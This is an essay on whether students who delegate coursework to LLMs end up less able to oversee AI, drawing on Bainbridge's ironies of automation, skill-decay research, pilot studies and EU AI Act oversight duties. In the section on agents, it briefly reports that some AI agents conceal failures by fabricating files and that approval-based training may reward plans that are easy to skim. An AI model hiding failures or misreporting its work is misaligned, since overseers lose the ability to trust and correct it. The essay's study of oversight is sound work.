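# Does learning through AI tutors weaken the ability to oversee AI? Bainbridge's ironies of automation applied to learners

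## The claim and the terms it needs

Human oversight of AI means people monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping an AI system's work. It only works if those people know enough to notice when the system is wrong, and many of them now learn their subjects with the help of AI. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an AI system that produces text or code in reply to written requests. A student can ask one to explain a difficult idea or to do the homework outright. The economists Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite figures showing that ChatGPT has over 900 million weekly users, that people of college age send almost half of all messages to it, and that more than a quarter of those messages are about learning.

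In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job removes the practice its human supervisor needs when the automation fails. The question here is whether people who learn a subject by handing the work to an LLM similarly end up worse at checking AI.

A student in a first programming course might paste each week's assignment into an LLM and hand in the output. The programs run, and she passes. Two years later a company hires her to review code written by an AI system, reading each change before it goes into the product and rejecting the faulty ones. One day a change causes the program to drop the last record of every file without an error message. To spot the fault, she would have to trace a loop in her head, a skill the weekly assignments were meant to teach.

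Her work in the course was delegated learning, which means studying or practising by having an LLM do the task that should have built the skill. In the job, she lacks domain competence, which is knowledge and skill in the subject the AI is working on. This is different from skill at using AI, which she may have.

### Three links, and how each can break

The story ends badly only if three things are true, and each needs separate evidence. Delegation must reduce her learning, so that she leaves the course knowing less than she otherwise would have (the learning link). Catching the fault must require the competence she didn't gain (the oversight link). And the gap must last long enough to matter in her job (the persistence link).

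The learning link can fail because students can use an LLM without delegating their work to it. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it, with AI access assigned at random. Everyone then took an unaided test, which measures what people have learned by having them work without AI. The students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, and 3.9 points higher on another unaided test a week later. Most of those who used the AI asked it to explain things. The few who had it write for them handed in better essays that day, but had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later. This last comparison is weak evidence, since students chose how to use the AI and the delegators made up only 9 percent of AI users, at most a dozen or so people. Still, access to AI clearly need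 not lower learning, so the claim has to be about delegation. Some trials prevent delegation by using a guarded tutor, an LLM that gives hints and questions but withholds full answers, so good results in those trials are little evidence about what happens when students paste in their homework.

Knowledge and successful oversight don't always go together. A reviewer who knows very little may still stop the faulty change because an automated test caught it, while one who knows a great deal may approve it. Automation bias means following an automated system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point to earlier research in which experts also showed this bias, and training and instructions did not prevent it. If skilled reviewers miss most errors anyway, a student's failure to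 learn the skill harms her employer less than one would think.

Whether the persistence link holds depends on what learners do after the course. A learner might close the gap by writing code by hand for six months in a first job, but probably won't if AI writes all the code there. The gap could also persist but stop mattering. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, accept that people may not need to maintain the skill if AI assistants become near perfect in nearly all circumstances. They doubt that AI will reach that level in medicine, because new viruses and unusual injuries keep appearing.

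### Three reasons for missing the same fault

Suppose the graduate does let the faulty change through. She may have lacked the competence to spot the fault. She may instead have trusted the AI's note that the change was safe, which is automation bias. Or she may not have known that another team had changed the file format that morning, because an AI agent handled the merge. This is out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity, which means not knowing the current state of a process because a machine has been running it. Gan and Gan distinguish these three problems, which is useful because each has a different remedy.

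We can tell them apart by imagining that the AI is taken away. Automation bias disappears immediately, as Macnamara and colleagues note, because there is nothing left to defer to. Unfamiliarity disappears once she has read up on what happened, which may take an hour. Missing competence remains, so if she never learned to trace a loop, she still can't trace one. An experiment that only counts missed errors while the AI is running can't separate the three, and the claim about learners predicts only missing competence.

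### Why a score earned with help says little

*Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) defines performance as what people do during a task, often with outside support, and learning as a lasting change that lets them retain a skill and apply it elsewhere on their own. People could perform well without learning long before AI. For example, a student who crams the night before an exam can do well and remember nothing a month later.

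Some invented numbers show how much an LLM can blur a difference in what students know. Suppose an exam has 100 questions, and the LLM alone gets 90 right. Ana, who wrote her own programs during the course, would score 75 without help. Ben, who delegated his, would score 65. Both sit the exam with the LLM open, hand in its answers and correct the mistakes they notice. Ana fixes four of the ten wrong answers and scores 94, while Ben fixes two and scores 92. The ten-point gap between them has shrunk to two, which a teacher would hardly notice. But those two points are what matters for oversight, because they come entirely from catching the LLM's errors, and Ana catches twice as many as Ben.

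The problem gets worse if a researcher compares a class of students like Ben, who use the LLM, with a class of students like Ana, who work without it. Ben's class scores 92 and Ana's scores 75, so AI seems to have raised learning by 17 points. When both classes are tested without the LLM, Ben's scores 65 and Ana's scores 75. Researchers usually report such gaps as a standard deviation (SD) effect, which is the difference between the groups divided by the spread of scores. This lets readers compare results from different tests. If the spread is 20 points, the first comparison gives +0.85 SD and the second gives −0.5 SD, for the same students and the same course.

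Dividing by the spread affects real results too. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gain fell by almost half over the week when measured in points, from 7.2 to 3.9, but only from 0.28 to 0.21 when measured in SD, because scores on the later test were closer together.

Helped scores appear in published research. Yan and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of other studies) of 69 studies on ChatGPT and similar tools in education, which found an improvement in academic performance of about 0.7 SD. They think the figure probably reflects success on the task at hand. A blog post, *The Wrong Test* (2026), relays a count from the meta-analysis that supports their suspicion. Of the 51 studies behind the performance estimate, nine let students use ChatGPT during the test, 33 did not report whether they did, and only nine clearly barred it. So a large positive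 result from this literature can't count against the learning link unless we know whether students had AI help during the test.

### Losing a skill and never having it

Skill decay is the loss of a skill through disuse. Failure to acquire means never building a skill because the learner skipped the practice it requires. Medical writers call these deskilling and never-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds mis-skilling, where someone learns a distorted version of a skill from wrong AI output that they did not check.

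Decay and failure to acquire can produce the same unaided score. A programmer with ten years of practice might score 80 before her team adopts AI and 65 three years later, a recorded loss of 15 points. Her colleague Ben might score 20 when his course begins and 65 at the end. His gain of 45 points looks like success, but his record doesn't show that he would have reached 75 by writing the programs himself.

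To find decay, a researcher can test the same people without AI before and after a period of using it, preferably alongside colleagues who did not use it, since scores can fall for other reasons. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, calls deskilling the most visible of these failures because earlier assessments exist for comparison. The same method would show learners making progress, so failure to acquire a skill only shows up in comparison with other learners who did the practice. Researchers should assign learners to the groups at random, because students who delegate may differ from the rest to begin with. Macnamara and colleagues expect the group with a strong AI assistant in such an experiment to pull ahead quickly, then fall behind the other group once the experimenters take the assistant away. Testing the persistence link would require a further test weeks or months later.

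People may not notice that they have lost a skill or never learned it. Macnamara and colleagues suggest that a surgeon who keeps operating successfully with an AI assistant has little reason to suspect that her own judgement has slipped, and that learners can mistake the ease of working with AI for understanding. The remedies also differ. *AI as Teammate* treats decay as the easier case in principle, since the person can go back to the practice that AI displaced. Someone who never had the skill needs to be taught it from the start.

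### Who does the overseeing

The claim does not apply equally to everyone who checks AI. An ordinary user who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, and wonders whether to believe the answer, usually has no domain competence in pharmacology and was never going to study it. Delegated learning could weaken her ability to check AI only in subjects she did study. But there are many such users, and no one else checks the answers they accept.

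A professional who signs off AI work, such as the code reviewer or a radiologist who confirms an AI's reading of a scan, is in a different position. Other people rely on the signature and assume that the signer became competent through a course and some years of practice. The three links would do the most damage here if they all held.

Some specialists also evaluate AI systems themselves. They design tests for new models, read the logs of what an AI agent did, or judge whether a system is safe to release. They need domain competence in the field they are testing and knowledge of how models fail. Employers can select and train this small group carefully, but the recruits have taken the same courses as everyone else.

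Having plenty of one kind of checker does not make up for a shortage of another. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 59.8 percent and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 31.9 percent, so each chair had more papers to handle on average.

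### What European law asks of overseers

The question matters for public policy because the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires competent human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of these systems: software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates people for credit, and safety components in infrastructure such as transport. Reviewing ordinary AI-written code is not on the list, so the requirement would usually not apply to the graduate in the example.

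Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. People must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisations that use such systems, which the Act calls deployers, must give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them (European Commission, *Article 26*). The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that an amendment in July 2026 did not change that wording.

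The same amendment did delay the start dates, and neither duty applies as of December 2026. The National Law Review reported that the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in hiring, education and credit. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025).

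So there is a year or more to work out what "necessary competence" means, and the law gives little guidance. Gan and Gan observe that it does not specify how overseers keep their competence when AI does the routine work. Article 4 sets a separate, more general duty to support AI literacy among staff, but after the amendment organisations need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from deployers' obligations.

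The World Economic Forum article *The oversight paradox* turns this gap into a general warning that checking requires expertise, which comes from practice that AI has taken over. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. This example concerns skill decay, since the lawyer used to draft contracts. The article also claims that many of today's overseers could no longer do the work unaided, but it gives no measurements.

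### The case that oversight will rest on something else

Even if students write much less code, their ability to oversee AI may not suffer. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, expect the human role to shift towards specifying what the AI should do and verifying its output. They also point to calculators, which teachers once feared for similar reasons. Two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculator use improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* lists deskilling, never-skilling and "restructuring" as possible futures for doctors. In restructuring, doctors would memorise less and do more critical checking of what the AI produces.

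Tools may also take over much of the checking. In Gan and Gan's model, a better automated checker can substitute for human skill as long as it works, so a reviewer needs to know less to reach the same result. AI may also already outperform experts in some fields. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts get about 65 percent right and the leading model of 2026 about 94 percent, according to the World Economic Forum article. If the gap is that large, an expert's own knowledge won't catch many of the remaining mistakes, and oversight would need tools even if every student did all her homework without AI.

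These points are serious and mostly concern the oversight link. The calculator comparison is the weakest of them. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to work out what to calculate, whereas an LLM can do both. Margondai and colleagues raise this difference, though they call it a hypothesis with limited support so far. Relying on tools also has a weakness, because someone must notice when they stop working. Gan and Gan mention that code can compile even when the security scanner has failed to analyse it, so production continues without the check.

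Whether verification is a separate skill is harder to judge. People learn to assess things they can't make themselves, and perhaps a course could teach code review directly to students who have written very little code. Gan and Gan likewise think people can keep the ability to check without keeping every task through which they once learned it, and that simulations or designed exercises might serve instead. Whether these substitutes would work has to be tested for each task.

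## Bainbridge's argument and how far it fits a learner

The worry about learners is based on an argument in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about people who run process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that leads to the opposite of what people expect. Engineers expected automation to make the human operator less important. She argued that the operator may become more important as the control system becomes more advanced, and that automation takes away the practice the operator needs.

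### What automation leaves for the operator

A designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and, when it fails, takes over or calls someone more experienced.

Taking over from automation requires manual skill. Suppose the temperature in a tank has to rise by ten degrees. An experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the temperature climbs smoothly. A beginner overshoots, then corrects too far, and the temperature swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching the automation may control the tank like a beginner again. When the temperature swings, she can't easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or her last adjustment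 was wrong. She also takes over when something has already failed, so the job needs more skill than usual.

Finding the fault requires knowledge of how the process behaves, and Bainbridge saw two obstacles for people who only monitor machines. First, people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often. Her example was a school subject in which readers had passed an exam and which they had ignored ever since. Second, people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Trainees taught in a classroom without practical exercises probably won't understand much of it or remember it later. Her argument therefore covers both skill decay, as with the forgotten school subject, and failure to acquire the skill, as with trainees who get no exercises.

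Operators who run a plant by hand also keep a current picture of it in their heads, made up of predictions and decisions they will need later. This picture takes time to build, so some manual operators came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must step in suddenly has no such picture, and this out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity adds to any lack of skill.

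### Why watching is no easier

Watching a system and calling a supervisor when something goes wrong is harder than it seems. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, and then somebody must notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

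Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. A company installs the computer because it controls the process better than the operator does, then tells the operator to make sure it is working properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, she can't check its decisions as it makes them. She can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, she has no sound basis for judging them, so Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task".

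More practice wouldn't help this operator, because even the best manual controller couldn't keep up. Nor would it help code reviewers if LLMs surpassed all of them. The claim about learners therefore depends on there being errors that only a competent person can catch.

Bainbridge's remedies for lost skill were mostly forms of practice. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short time each shift or, if that was out of the question, use a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to cover general problem-solving strategies. Operators get this kind of experience every day in a plant with frequent alarms, but almost never in a very reliable one. She therefore suggested, as perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training.

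### People who never did the work by hand

Most of Bainbridge's 1983 paper is about experienced people who lose a skill, but one remark is about people who may never acquire it. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day, which were monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills.

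If Bainbridge was right, a plant automated in 1980 might run safely for twenty years because its staff had learned the job by hand. Its owners couldn't tell from that record how well the plant would run with people hired afterwards, and any problems would appear late, as the older operators retired. Software companies may be in this position now. Nearly all senior engineers who review AI-written code learned to program before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so their success in catching errors is weak evidence of how well their replacements will do. Bainbridge was only raising a concern, though, and had no data on later generations of operators.

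Automation can also hide that someone's skill was never sound. Strauch's 2017 tribute to Bainbridge's paper, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, describes the 1994 crash of a small airliner approaching Columbus, Ohio. The captain had failed his first test to become a first officer and later his first test to become a captain, though he passed each on the second attempt. At another airline, only about 2 percent of pilots failed such tests. In both failed tests he had trouble with instrument approaches, in which pilots descend towards the runway without relying on the view outside. A first officer who flew with him in the month before the crash said he usually let the autopilot fly these approaches. The autopilot controlled the aircraft's path but not its speed. On the last flight, in freezing weather with no view outside, it held the path accurately while the captain let the speed fall until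 the aircraft stalled.

Bainbridge predicted that automation would erode skills, but in this accident, on Strauch's reading, it hid a weakness the captain already had. Similarly, a student who passes a programming course using an LLM's output has a record that looks the same as that of someone who can program. The captain's tests at least revealed his problem, whereas a course that allows LLMs throughout might never reveal the student's. Still, one accident can't show how often this happens, and investigators already know the outcome when they look for causes.

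Strauch, who worked on several accident investigations at the US National Transportation Safety Board, concluded that the ironies remained unresolved. He described a cruise ship whose second mate took manual control because he couldn't explain the ship's turns. Like the beginner at the tank, the second mate caused larger and larger swings, and 298 people were hurt. Strauch expected such cases to continue, because no complex system is free of faults and the public will want a person available to deal with them. Companies also have little financial reason to train that person beyond what regulators require.

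Yet accidents became rarer over the same decades. Two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States when Bainbridge wrote. By the time Strauch wrote, the country had gone four years without a fatal crash of a commercial jet. He attributed the decline to better equipment, procedures, training and safety oversight.

Overseers can get worse at their job while the whole system gets safer. Suppose an AI system introduces 100 faults a year and reviewers catch 60, so 40 reach customers. A better system introduces 20, and less skilled reviewers catch 6. The share caught falls from 60 percent to 30, but only 14 faults reach customers. Whether this is better overall depends on how much damage those 14 do.

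### Where a learner resembles the operator

Bainbridge's argument fits learners most closely in a short passage on computers that give advice. She wrote that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly and less smoothly than those who work out the actions themselves, and that following advice gives them "no practice in being 'intelligent'". Such an operator presses the buttons without having to decide what to do, much like a student who copies an LLM's solution and hands it in as homework. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* uses the term "autopilot performance" for good work that students produce with AI while learning little.

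Automation can also make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy ones. In a programming course, the easy parts are the early exercises, which are also the ones an LLM is most likely to get right. A student who delegates them reaches later work, such as finding a fault in a long program, without the habits that work requires.

Bainbridge made a more tentative suggestion about displays. Memory research had indicated that people remember information better the more they have thought about its meaning, so she wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they could take it in without thinking. One could ask the same about an LLM's polished explanations, but Contractor and Reyes found gains in a group that mostly asked for explanations, which is evidence against a general worry that such explanations hinder learning.

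### Where the resemblance ends

A learner has no skill to lose. Bainbridge's operator could refresh her skills by taking manual control for part of each shift, but someone who had never run the plant would learn little from doing so without a teacher. The harm to a learner also depends on what she would have done without the LLM. If she would have copied a friend's homework, the LLM has done her no harm.

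The same person can be both an expert and a learner. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician with long general experience may meet a type of case she hardly knows. She has little skill with such cases to lose through disuse, but AI could keep her from building it.

Learners and operators also have different motives, and here the learner looks worse off. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Being able to take over was part of their status and made a dull job bearable. A student with an assignment due at midnight has an incentive to let AI do the work, and she can use it without anyone setting it up for her.

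Errors are much more common in LLM output than failures are in a reliable plant. Even the leading model of 2026 gets about 6% of questions wrong on GPQA, a doctoral-level science test. A regular user therefore encounters mistakes often, and each one she notices gives her some practice in checking, much as frequent alarms do for an operator. But LLM errors are harder to notice than alarms. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, while a wrong answer from an LLM usually looks like a right one.

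Frequent errors don't guarantee that users will be cautious, either. Macnamara and colleagues cite reviews of older automation which found that, for people under heavy workload, an aid does more harm than good once its accuracy falls below roughly 70 percent. Some users kept relying on such aids even though they would have performed better alone. As LLMs improve and make fewer errors, their users come closer to the position of the operator in a reliable plant.

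People overseeing AI also often have time to check its work. An operator may have seconds or minutes before a fault gets out of hand, while a code reviewer can usually run the program, read the documentation or ask a colleague. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Having time makes the impossible task of monitoring more manageable, because the reviewer no longer has to keep up with the machine. It helps much less when the reviewer lacks the necessary competence, unless she uses the time to learn what she should have learned in the course.

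The largest difference is that a tutor is meant to produce skill, whereas a control system is meant to run the plant, and the operator's skill was a by-product of running it by hand. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which describes how to train LLM tutors by rewarding good teaching, treats every message from the tutor as a way both to find out what the student knows and to change it without handing over the solution. No computer in the 1983 paper is designed to do anything like this. An LLM can set exercises, mark them and set harder ones, so it can add practice as well as remove it.

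### How much help a learner should get

Researchers who build teaching software face a similar problem, which Koedinger and Aleven named the assistance dilemma in 2007. A teacher or program can give information, which saves time and keeps the student accurate, or withhold it, so the student has to produce it herself. According to *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (2022), too much help leads to shallow learning, while too little leads to frustration and wasted time. Koedinger and Aleven's approach starts by withholding information and adds help as the student needs it, from yes-or-no feedback to hints.

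Bainbridge's argument explains why doing the work for people deprives them of practice, but her operators had already learned their trade, so she had less reason to consider a beginner who is stuck. A student who stares at an error message for two hours isn't practising much either. *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* reports a comparison by McLaren and colleagues in which a chemistry tutor gave students fully worked examples, a middle level of help or no tutoring. Students who got the middle level learned the most.

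The right amount of guidance probably changes as people learn. Guidance that supports a beginner can become useless or even disruptive once she has a framework of her own, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls the expertise reversal effect. Novices need guidance most, which complicates any simple rule that they should stay away from AI, but they do need to avoid having the exercise done for them.

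LLMs make the dilemma worse because they can produce the work the student is supposed to do. A traditional hint system contains only the hints its designers wrote, whereas an LLM can write the essay or program that the teacher will grade. *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026) makes a similar point about students who invent mathematics problems. LLMs also take little effort to use, since a student can get a full solution by pasting in the question. Students overuse help that takes no effort and give up on help that takes too much, according to the research that *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) draws on.

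LLMs also seem to lean towards giving help when they can choose whether to give it. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, had a small LLM play a student working through 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. Another LLM, playing the teacher, saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a message. The four models tested as teachers interrupted 90 percent of the time on average, after seeing less than a fifth of the reasoning. One of them, GPT-5.2, interrupted 98 percent of the attempts that would have ended in a correct answer.

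On 30 of the brain teasers, human teachers who saw the reasoning piece by piece interrupted 74 percent of the time, on average about three quarters of the way through. The LLMs interrupted 94 percent of the time, about a quarter of the way through, and revealed the full solution in 14 percent of their messages, compared with 5 percent for people.

The models interrupted so readily partly because they couldn't see how the attempt would end. When they could see the whole attempt and whether the answer was right, they interrupted fewer than 3 percent of the successful attempts. The set-up also differs from ordinary use, where the student usually decides when to ask for help. Teo and colleagues found that the help didn't reliably improve the simulated student's answers to similar new problems, but this is weak evidence about people, because an LLM playing a student doesn't build skill through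 practice. The experiment is better evidence about the teachers, and suggests that a student who wants hints from a general-purpose chatbot may have to ask for them explicitly or use a guarded tutor.

### From autopilots to AI assistants

In 2024, Macnamara and colleagues extended the worry about automation to AI assistants, using radiology and robotic surgery as examples. Conventional automation, as they describe it, follows its developers' rules and gives the same output for the same input. An autopilot typically disengages when conditions leave its normal range, leaving the pilots to decide what to do. An AI assistant helps with the expert judgement itself, such as whether a mark on a scan is malignant. Mentally demanding skills tend to decay more than mainly physical ones, a pattern that also appeared in tests of airline pilots. Macnamara and colleagues therefore expect AI assistants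 to cause more skill decay than autopilots have.

The prediction for learners depends on what a tool is meant to achieve. A teaching aid designed to make students able to work alone is unlikely to hinder them. An aid that prepares trainees to work alongside AI might hinder them. For example, a radiology trainee who learned with one could end up less able to spot abnormalities. A general-purpose chatbot fits neither description, because the student decides each time whether to learn from it or have it do the work. The prediction therefore doesn't settle what happens with chatbots, which are the most common case.

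Macnamara and colleagues also describe three illusions that AI might encourage in learners. Learners may believe they understand something more deeply than they do, or that they have considered every possibility when they have considered only those the AI offered. They may also believe the AI is objective and overlook the biases of its developers and training data. A reviewer who believes the AI is objective sees less reason to check its output, however much she knows about the subject.

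All of this is theory. Macnamara and colleagues collected no data, and at the time they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. Their inference from autopilots is reasonable for someone who accepts an assistant's answers, but weaker for someone who argues with the assistant, because nobody can argue with an autopilot.

### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the stronger claim that supervising AI agents damages the abilities that supervision needs. An AI agent carries out many steps on a user's behalf, such as editing files or sending messages. The user has to approve step after step and gradually stops reading what she approves. Agents also produce plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can properly review them, so the user loses much of the time that makes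 ordinary LLM output easier to check than a chemical plant. Some agents also conceal their failures, for example by fabricating files.

Overseers cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests, and in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. People who rely on such shortcuts look for evidence themselves less often, so their critical skills weaken further. Beginners may never develop the basic skills they need to become experts.

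Mitchell and colleagues add a mechanism with no counterpart in the 1983 paper. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. If tired overseers approve confident, easily skimmed plans without reading them closely, training will reward such plans, and later overseers will see more of them. An industrial control system in 1983 didn't adapt to what its operator would accept. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't measure it.

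Their slogan, that oversight degrades the overseer, covers several problems, not all of them lasting. Much of their evidence concerns tiredness and shortcuts, and some consists of developers' own accounts of reviewing code. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an LLM, but writing an essay is not overseeing an AI system. Their evidence that overseers suffer a lasting loss of competence is therefore weaker than the slogan suggests. The claim about learners doesn't depend on such a loss, because it concerns what people failed to learn before they began overseeing AI.

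Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views, including the view that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They add that agents are changing faster than research on their users. These points show that adapting to agents is harder than adapting to search engines was, but not that people will fail to do it.

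Some argue that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Others partly agree, but respond that users rarely study explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface cures exhaustion. Their response is more convincing for people who never learned the subject. A reviewer has to understand databases to get much help from a complete record of what an agent did to one.

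The last view is that alignment, meaning AI systems that reliably do what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated this, that regulations already require oversight, and that one of the main alignment methods relies on ratings from the same people whose judgement is in doubt. If alignment did succeed completely, neither the oversight link nor the claim about learners would matter. In the meantime, Mitchell and colleagues propose design changes and regular unaided practice.

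### A criticism of human-factors thinking

In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) criticise their own field, human factors (the study of how people work with machines), for treating people as unreliable machine parts and trying to standardise them through training, procedures and design. They think human variability keeps systems running, because real work never quite matches what designers imagined. In one example, anaesthetic teams had to rearrange a new monitoring display before every procedure so that they could follow rapid changes in a patient's blood pressure. Hollnagel and Dekker argue mostly from cases like this and don't measure how often such adaptation helps or harms.

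Their objection is relevant to teaching people to check AI without teaching them to do the work. They criticise training that gives workers only the competence a job requires, an approach they associate with Frederick Taylor's scientific management of 1911. A course that taught graduates to check AI-written code against a list of known faults would be training of this kind. It might work well for the faults on the list, but a reviewer who met an unlisted one would need the broader knowledge that the course left out. Bainbridge wanted operators to learn general strategies for the same reason.

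Hollnagel and Dekker also name an assumption that Bainbridge did not explicitly discuss, the substitution principle, which holds that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. They think this generally fails when the parts of a system affect each other, as people and their tools do. The claim about learners can rest on the same assumption if it counts delegated homework as lost practice and treats everything else as unchanged. A student with an LLM may take on bigger projects and read more code, or she may stop going to lectures. People who say that an LLM only saves typing and leaves the thinking to the student make the same assumption. Researchers can't tell which side is right by listing the tasks an LLM takes over, so they need to test students working without one.

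## Studies of pilots and other operators of automated systems

Psychologists were testing how people perform without automation long before LLMs appeared, mostly with pilots in flight simulators. Much of what they found supports Bainbridge, but some studies are about skill decay, some about out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity and some about automation bias.

### How fast unused skills fade

The best-known estimate of skill decay comes from a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues. They pooled 189 results from 53 articles in which people learned a task, stopped practising it and took a test later. According to Tatel's summary in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), performance hardly changed within a day of training but was about 1.4 SD lower after a year or more without practice. A drop of that size would move an average performer into the bottom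 tenth of the original group. Performance fell more on tasks that demanded problem-solving or decisions (1.15 SD) than on mainly physical ones (0.75 SD).

The results between those endpoints are erratic. The average loss was about 1 SD after gaps of one to seven days, 1.5 SD after eight to fourteen days, and only 0.65 SD after one to three months. People don't regain a skill by going longer without practice, so the studies must have differed in their tasks and methods. The figure for gaps of more than a year is rough because it is based on only three results.

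Tatel had many more studies to draw on, including some of doctors and medical students who go months without performing a procedure. In one, only 5 percent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in it. The journal version of the meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 SD for each month of disuse, and people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months. For speed, the same loss took about 13 months. Even occasional chances to use a skill seemed to slow the loss of accuracy.

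These averages cover only skills with a physical component, such as typing or inserting a breathing tube, so they are a poor guide to how long a programmer remembers how to trace a loop. Mental skills may fade faster. Arthur and colleagues' comparison suggests this, and so does *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis in which greater cognitive demands were associated with greater decay.

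Disuse rarely erases a skill completely, though. Tatel describes some of the earliest experiments, in which psychologists used themselves as subjects. One of them, Hill, learned to type over five months of daily practice, then tested how quickly the skill came back after 25 years without practice and again after 50, when Hill was over 80. People in these early studies usually couldn't match their old scores at once, but they relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it. Someone who once programmed by hand has this advantage even after years of reviewing AI-written code, unlike someone who delegated her whole course to AI.

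### Pilots who supervise instead of flying

Unlike Hill, who stopped typing, airline pilots who use automation still sit in front of the instruments, and their procedures require them to check what the computer does. That might be enough to keep them in practice. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots into a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

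The pilots still flew well by hand, though only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised without either the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows pilots which way to steer. On the arrival, the only phase they also flew on autopilot, they did not stray from their assigned course, speed or height significantly more often with both systems off.

The thinking skills needed for manual flight held up less well. Casner and colleagues had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer that normally stores and follows the route. All had learned to do this in training, but none had practised it recently. Nearly all could still operate the equipment, but many failed to keep track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point for breaking off the approach by two nautical miles or more, six flew the wrong heading afterwards,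 and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. When the pilot's altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. Five never visibly checked the cockpit's other altimeters, which were working, and all five drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned height. In a harder test, a blockage made every airspeed reading false. Fifteen pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times before they sorted out the problem.

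Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better in these tests. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't prepare pilots for others. Pilots in the tests noticed problems easily but struggled to work out what to do about them, which is worrying for oversight. A code reviewer may likewise sense that a change looks odd but approve it because she doesn't know what to check.

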